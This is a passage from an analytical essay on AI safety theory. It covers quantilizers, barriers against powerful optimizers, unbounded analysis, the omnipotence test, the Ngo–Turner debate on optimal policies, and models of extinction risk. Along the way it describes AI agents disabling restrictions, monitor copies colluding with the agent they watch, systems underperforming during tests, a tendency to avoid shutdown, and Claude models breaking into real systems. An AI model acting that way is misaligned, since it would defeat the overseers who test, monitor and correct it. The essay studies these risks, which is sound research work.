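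Settling for "good enough" also leaves open which acceptable option the agent takes, and one of them might be building a maximizer. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) uses this freedom for safety. Its agent gets a range of acceptable results, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each, and chooses among the ways to achieve it using separate criteria that favour cautious behaviour. The algorithm guarantees that the expected result falls in the range, provided the agent has an accurate model of a finite world in which no state recurs. This guarantee covers only averages, and a coin toss between buying no fruit and buying twenty pieces also averages ten.

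MIRI argues that building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing a decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it. This protection weakens if people routinely hand their work to powerful AI agents, because delegation is then normal. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor. Its operators may also lower q to get better results, which raises the risk until something goes wrong, perhaps suddenly.

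### Barriers that other people maintain

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine an argument about extremely powerful optimizers. Its fourth premise is that restrictions on an agent will fail by default if the agent is powerful enough. Whatever enforces a restriction is part of the world the agent acts in, so the agent might disable the enforcement, work through people or other machines, or do something its designers didn't foresee. Kovarik and colleagues don't say whether the argument is correct, and they point out that this much power may be unreachable.

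The premise is plausible if the barrier stays fixed while the agent keeps getting stronger, but barriers can get stronger too, and the agent's rivals and supervisors can use AI themselves. Genewein and colleagues mention Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that advanced AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. In that case, no single agent gets far ahead of everybody else, and an agent that tries to seize power faces banks, courts, competitors and other AI systems that can resist. Tarsney argues that such rivals make the attempt riskier and less attractive.

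Whether an optimizer can remove the constraint depends partly on speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, if a law takes three years to pass, AI developers will have about a thousand times as much effective compute when it takes effect as they had when lawmakers started. Supervisors who use the latest AI systems can adapt much faster, but they have to trust those systems.

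Having many agents helps only if they don't all fail in the same way. Suppose a harmful plan has a 10% chance of getting past any one monitor. With five independent monitors, the chance of getting past all of them is one in 100,000. If the monitors are copies of the same model and share its blind spots, the chance could still be close to 10%. Copies might also cooperate with the agent they are supposed to watch.

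Gradual deployment gives people a chance to find and repair weak barriers while the failures are still small. It works less well against an agent that behaves well until it is strong enough to get past them. A barrier that has held against every agent so far may fail against a more capable one, so developers need to test it with an attacker at least as capable as the system they plan to release. Often the only attacker that strong is the new system itself, and it may not try its hardest during the test.

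## What is reasoning about unlimited optimizers good for?

Developers can reason about a system more capable than any that exists, even though they can't test one. Yudkowsky and MIRI have defended doing this by imagining machines with unlimited computing power. The article *Unbounded analysis* describes the method as working out what a program would do on an impossibly large computer.

### Perfect chess on an impossible computer

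The article's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right about the person, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does.

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly:

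1. List every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until each game ends. The list is finite if a game counts as a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.
2. Score each ending 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Work backwards. On the program's turn, a position is worth as much as its best continuation. On the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the continuation that is worst for the program.
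4. Play the move with the highest value.

Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible chess games. IBM's Deep Blue searched some 200 million positions a second, according to MIT Technology Review's *Best of 2015* (2015), so going through every game would have taken it more than 10^100 years. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, by searching only part of the tree of moves and estimating the value of the positions where it stopped. Programmers had several new ideas in between, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that can't affect the choice of move. Nobody could have thought of it without first having the idea of a tree of moves. With 35 legal moves per turn and a search eight turns deep, pruning can cut the number of final positions from about 2 trillion to about 3 million.

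The article concludes that someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem is. MIRI made the same argument in 2015, using the example of a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get a high score from an indestructible box, brute force would work. The computer could try every program up to some length as an explanation of the box, keep those that fit its observations, and choose the actions they predict will score best. (If the box were breakable, the best plan would probably be to open it and change the score.) But diamond doesn't come with a score, so the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own predictions and still recognize them after discovering that atoms are made of smaller things. MIRI said nobody knew how to write that program, even with that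 much computing power.

MIRI says it reasons about unlimited machines to find the basic concepts, and that nobody should expect to run the resulting algorithms. Chess shows that this can work, but it is a favourable example because the rules are known exactly. MIRI acknowledged that trial and error had produced many useful AI systems without much theory, but argued that it would not be enough to make a smarter-than-human system safe. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI for many years, later came to feel that their own alignment research had failed. That leaves chess as the method's best success, though it doesn't prove that the method was at fault.

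### What the method can leave out

*Unbounded analysis* lists several pitfalls. The most obvious is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes are harder to catch.

Another is to simplify away the confusing part of the problem. Suppose we want to know how an AI could build a successor and be confident that the successor will keep the same goals. If we assume that the AI can simulate its successor exactly, the problem becomes trivial. But a machine that exactly simulates another has to be the larger of the two, so the assumption rules out the case we cared about, an AI that builds something at least as capable as itself.

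We can also hide the confusion in a symbol. Researchers know how to specify an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal if an impermeable barrier separates it from the world, as with AIXI, but not one that might damage its own hardware. Somebody could add a term to the formula for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent itself", but unless they say how to calculate it, they have only named the problem. The article suggests that a paper being very easy to write is a warning sign of both mistakes.

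The article also separates unlimited computing power from other unrealistic assumptions, such as an agent that knows its environment perfectly or a world that doesn't change while the agent thinks. An argument may still hold without one of these assumptions but fail without another.

Even if we avoid these mistakes, real agents may not share the ideal agent's problems. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's papers. One expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb, and doubted that difficulties with perfectly logical reasoners would affect them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that if the rules of thumb approximate something that doesn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either.

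This isn't true in general. The exact expected value of the St. Petersburg game gives no usable price for a ticket, but averaging a thousand simulated games gives a sensible one. Soares agreed that agents reasoning with probabilities would probably escape the particular difficulty the reviewer had in mind, since people mostly manage to trust their own reasoning. His reply is more convincing as a reason to find out why an approximation works before relying on it.

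### Would it be safe if it were all-powerful?

Engineers can also use the unlimited case to look for flaws in a design. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an article Yudkowsky helped to write, asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do something terrible, developers should treat that as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power. The article compares this to NASA discovering that a rare alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. NASA wouldn't be satisfied that the next alignment is a century away, because correct software doesn't blow up the rocket under any alignment.

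Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. This plan fails the test, because an all-powerful AI could act before they reacted. An AI that pauses itself whenever it gains an ability nobody has approved could pass. Developers may still add outside barriers, such as a room that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence.

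A system that fails the test may never hurt anyone. A trading program that maximizes only profit would fail, since with unlimited power it could take everybody's money. On a real exchange, it might trade for years without harm. The test doesn't show how much power the program would need to become dangerous, or whether it will ever have that much.

No system could meet the description in the test. *The Power of Intelligence* points out that in chaotic systems, tiny quantum uncertainties grow until they affect large-scale motion, so some important facts about the future are unknowable at any level of intelligence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an AI could far outmatch us without being omniscient. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes one equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed.

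Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe either, because some dangers come from an agent's ignorance and disappear when we imagine it knowing everything. A driverless car designed to avoid accidents would never hit a pedestrian if it had complete information, but it might if its camera were dirty.

Christiano objected to a demanding version of the test, in which one part of an AI becomes all-knowing while the rest does not. He thought safety in that case would be nice but very ambitious, and unnecessary if designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap between the parts is safe. Yudkowsky replied that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead of the others, then limit that part or shut down. That seems a sensible precaution, though the detector is also one of the parts and must stay capable enough to monitor the others.

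### A cow of infinite weight

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the unlimited case is worth studying. In an online exchange with Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, he called it misguided to think about optimal policies. He wrote that the best possible arrangement of human neurons for having children would probably include huge amounts of knowledge at birth, which doesn't help predict what people do.

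Turner defended studying optimal policies as a simplified first step. It is easier to prove theorems about perfect behaviour than about nearly perfect behaviour. Developers also often use training algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, so anyone whose design is safe only when the policy is less than optimal should be able to explain why.

Ngo answered that those proofs don't cover the neural networks people actually use. He also knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still say confidently that AlphaStar, a program that plays it very well, wouldn't take over the world. Turner compared Ngo's position to refusing to think about spherical cows because real cows aren't spheres. He said someone who starts with the sphere and then asks which differences matter will do better than someone who refuses to consider it.

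Ngo replied that some simple models describe a different thing altogether. AIXI is brute-force search, which he thinks only "happens to look the same in the infinite limit" as intelligence. Similarly, he sees a table of the best action in every situation as a cheat sheet rather than a skill. In his version of the spherical cow, Turner can make the cow spherical only by also making it infinitely heavy. Turner thinks his model predicts that the cow will roll downhill, but it actually predicts that the hill will fall into a black hole. This is close to Norton's point that an idealization is a second system with its own properties.

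Turner agreed that researchers should be more critical of their models, and gave an example of bad reasoning. Suppose the laws of physics would make an agent a god if it performed some convoluted series of actions. Becoming a god would then be optimal for nearly every goal, but a real agent might never find the right series. He thought avoiding shutdown was different. Even people can see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays on, so he thought a smarter agent would see it too. Similarly, he didn't know how Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves.

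Before leaving the discussion, Ngo also objected that the goals agents learn may be very different from reward functions. Neural networks might, for example, learn rules of conduct easily and long-term planning badly. Turner accepted that this mattered but remained highly sceptical that his theory made anyone reason worse.

He later added a note saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree". He wrote that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less impactful. He still finds the theorems interesting, but now thinks they apply to things like the goals an agent represents internally and uses in planning, not to optimal policies for a reward function.

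Turner's chess example still seems right. To predict that a strong player will avoid a move, we only have to find a better move that the player could also find, not the best one. But we do have to know what the player wants. If somebody had paid Kasparov to lose, he might have let Turner win in two moves. Ngo's last objection is probably more damaging than the cow, because it challenges the assumption that even Turner's cautious predictions depend on.

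### Finite, but nobody knows how large

Some people use "unbounded" without meaning infinite. *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, defines it as "finite yet without a known limit". The essay treats AI risk as the problem of optimization that is unbounded in this sense and that nobody can interrupt in practice, whether because it is too fast or because stopping it would require worldwide agreement. It compares safety measures to the buttresses of a cathedral. An engineer can design buttresses for a known range of forces, but if nobody knows how strong the force will be, no number of buttresses is certain to be enough.

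Conjecture gives two conditions under which maximizing a utility function would end badly. The outcomes people intended must score far below the maximum, and there must be some physically reachable score above which every outcome is terrible. Even a modest target, such as making 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, could lead an optimizer to reorganize the Earth if the goal also requires near certainty and permanence. The agent that keeps hiring guards for one house is another example of a modest goal leading to extreme action.

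This definition avoids Ngo's black hole, since it involves no infinite quantity. But it describes both the optimizer and our knowledge of it, and a limit we don't know may still be low. Suppose a disaster requires 40 bits of optimization, and we know only that a system's maximum is between 10 and 50 bits, with every value equally likely. The chance that the system can cause the disaster is then 25%. That is ample reason to strengthen the cathedral, but Conjecture's conclusion that such optimization "will" push us into the terrible outcomes holds only if the unknown limit is high enough.

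### How much optimization is too much?

Kovarik and colleagues' weak claim is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They separate this from a quantitative claim, which would estimate how much optimization that takes and how the amount depends on the goal. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that somebody could accept the weak claim and still not worry about AI, because they expect the necessary optimization to be out of reach.

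An intermediate claim is that some single level of optimization is dangerous for virtually every goal. Each of the spiked goals from earlier has a dangerous level, but the rarer the spike, the higher that level is. If spikes can be arbitrarily rare, no single level is dangerous for all of these goals.

A useful quantitative claim would identify at least three thresholds: where more optimization starts to make things worse, where the result becomes worse than not optimizing at all, and where everybody dies. The gaps between them determine how much warning people get. In the invented reward-model example, the true score fell slowly after its peak, which leaves plenty of room to notice the decline and correct the goal. With the spike, expected human value hardly changed before it collapsed, so there would be little warning. Maier and colleagues want a principled limit on optimization, and they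 would need a claim like this to decide where to set it.

### What would an informative model contain?

Kovarik and colleagues start with the example of a rocket to work out which models could test the weak claim. Alice has pointed the rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle this, however precise it is. A useful model can be inaccurate in many ways, but it has to include the Moon's motion and the rocket's travel time.

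They apply the same method to an argument for the weak claim and derive a necessary condition from each step. The table shows how these conditions apply to the warehouse robot from earlier, which ends the day by shutting down, charging, patrolling or sorting parcels.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Things people value, such as happiness, are not basic building blocks of the model | Fails: every outcome is a ready-made label |
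| A wrong goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Fails: there is nothing to dismantle |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction | Fails: there are no people |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough agent | At least one of: other agents that react flexibly, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, surprises for the designer | Fails: it has none of these |

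Two further conditions don't depend on the argument. First, whoever builds the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. The warehouse robot also fails this condition, since it exists only to illustrate a way of counting goals. Second, for a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are. The robot meets this condition because its best strategy is to pick the outcome with the highest reward.

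Adding a fifth outcome called "everyone dies" would not repair the model, because the share of goals that rank extinction first would depend on how many separate ways to die we listed, as with the states in Thorstad's Dreamland. The model would formally meet the extinction condition, but we would learn nothing about extinction from it. It can still illustrate how many goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is a narrower question.

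### Could the right model be too complex to solve?

Replacing the labels with physical detail would be a better repair, but the model would grow quickly. A warehouse with 100 objects, each in one of ten places, has 10^100 possible arrangements, even without people who might notice what the robot is doing. Kovarik and colleagues suspect this problem is general, because each condition seems to make a model harder to analyse. The real world meets every condition except the one about finding nearly optimal strategies and proving that they are nearly optimal.

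The alternative is to experiment, but that may require building increasingly powerful AI, which is dangerous if the claim is true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that extinction caused by AI is "invisible" to current scientific methods. In a summary of the paper, they add that AI researchers and computer scientists would have been unlikely to find evidence of the risk with their usual methods, even if the risk were real.

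If they are right, the lack of a proof is very weak evidence against the danger. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the danger is real. If researchers had a 90% chance of proving a real danger, and no chance of proving one that didn't exist, the lack of a proof should lower our estimate to 9%. If they had only a 1% chance of proving a real danger, our estimate should stay at almost 50%. But someone who starts at 5% can't use this reasoning to go higher, because we would also see no proof if there were no danger.

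Kovarik and colleagues leave open the more hopeful possibility of dividing the question into parts that simpler models can handle. Researchers already do some of this. Experiments with reward models measure how a flawed goal performs as optimization pressure grows, and the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems are evidence about how agents treat boundaries. Neither requires a model of extinction. But the parts may interact, since an agent that can get around restrictions may also be better at hiding a flawed goal from its testers.

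The condition about solving the model may also be stricter than necessary. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A game can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so the first player must be able to force a win. This rigorous proof about perfect play holds even on boards far too large for anyone to work out the winning moves. Somebody might find a similar proof about powerful agents in a model that nobody can solve. But it would probably prove only the weak claim, just as the Hex proof doesn't help estimate how good a player has to be to start winning.
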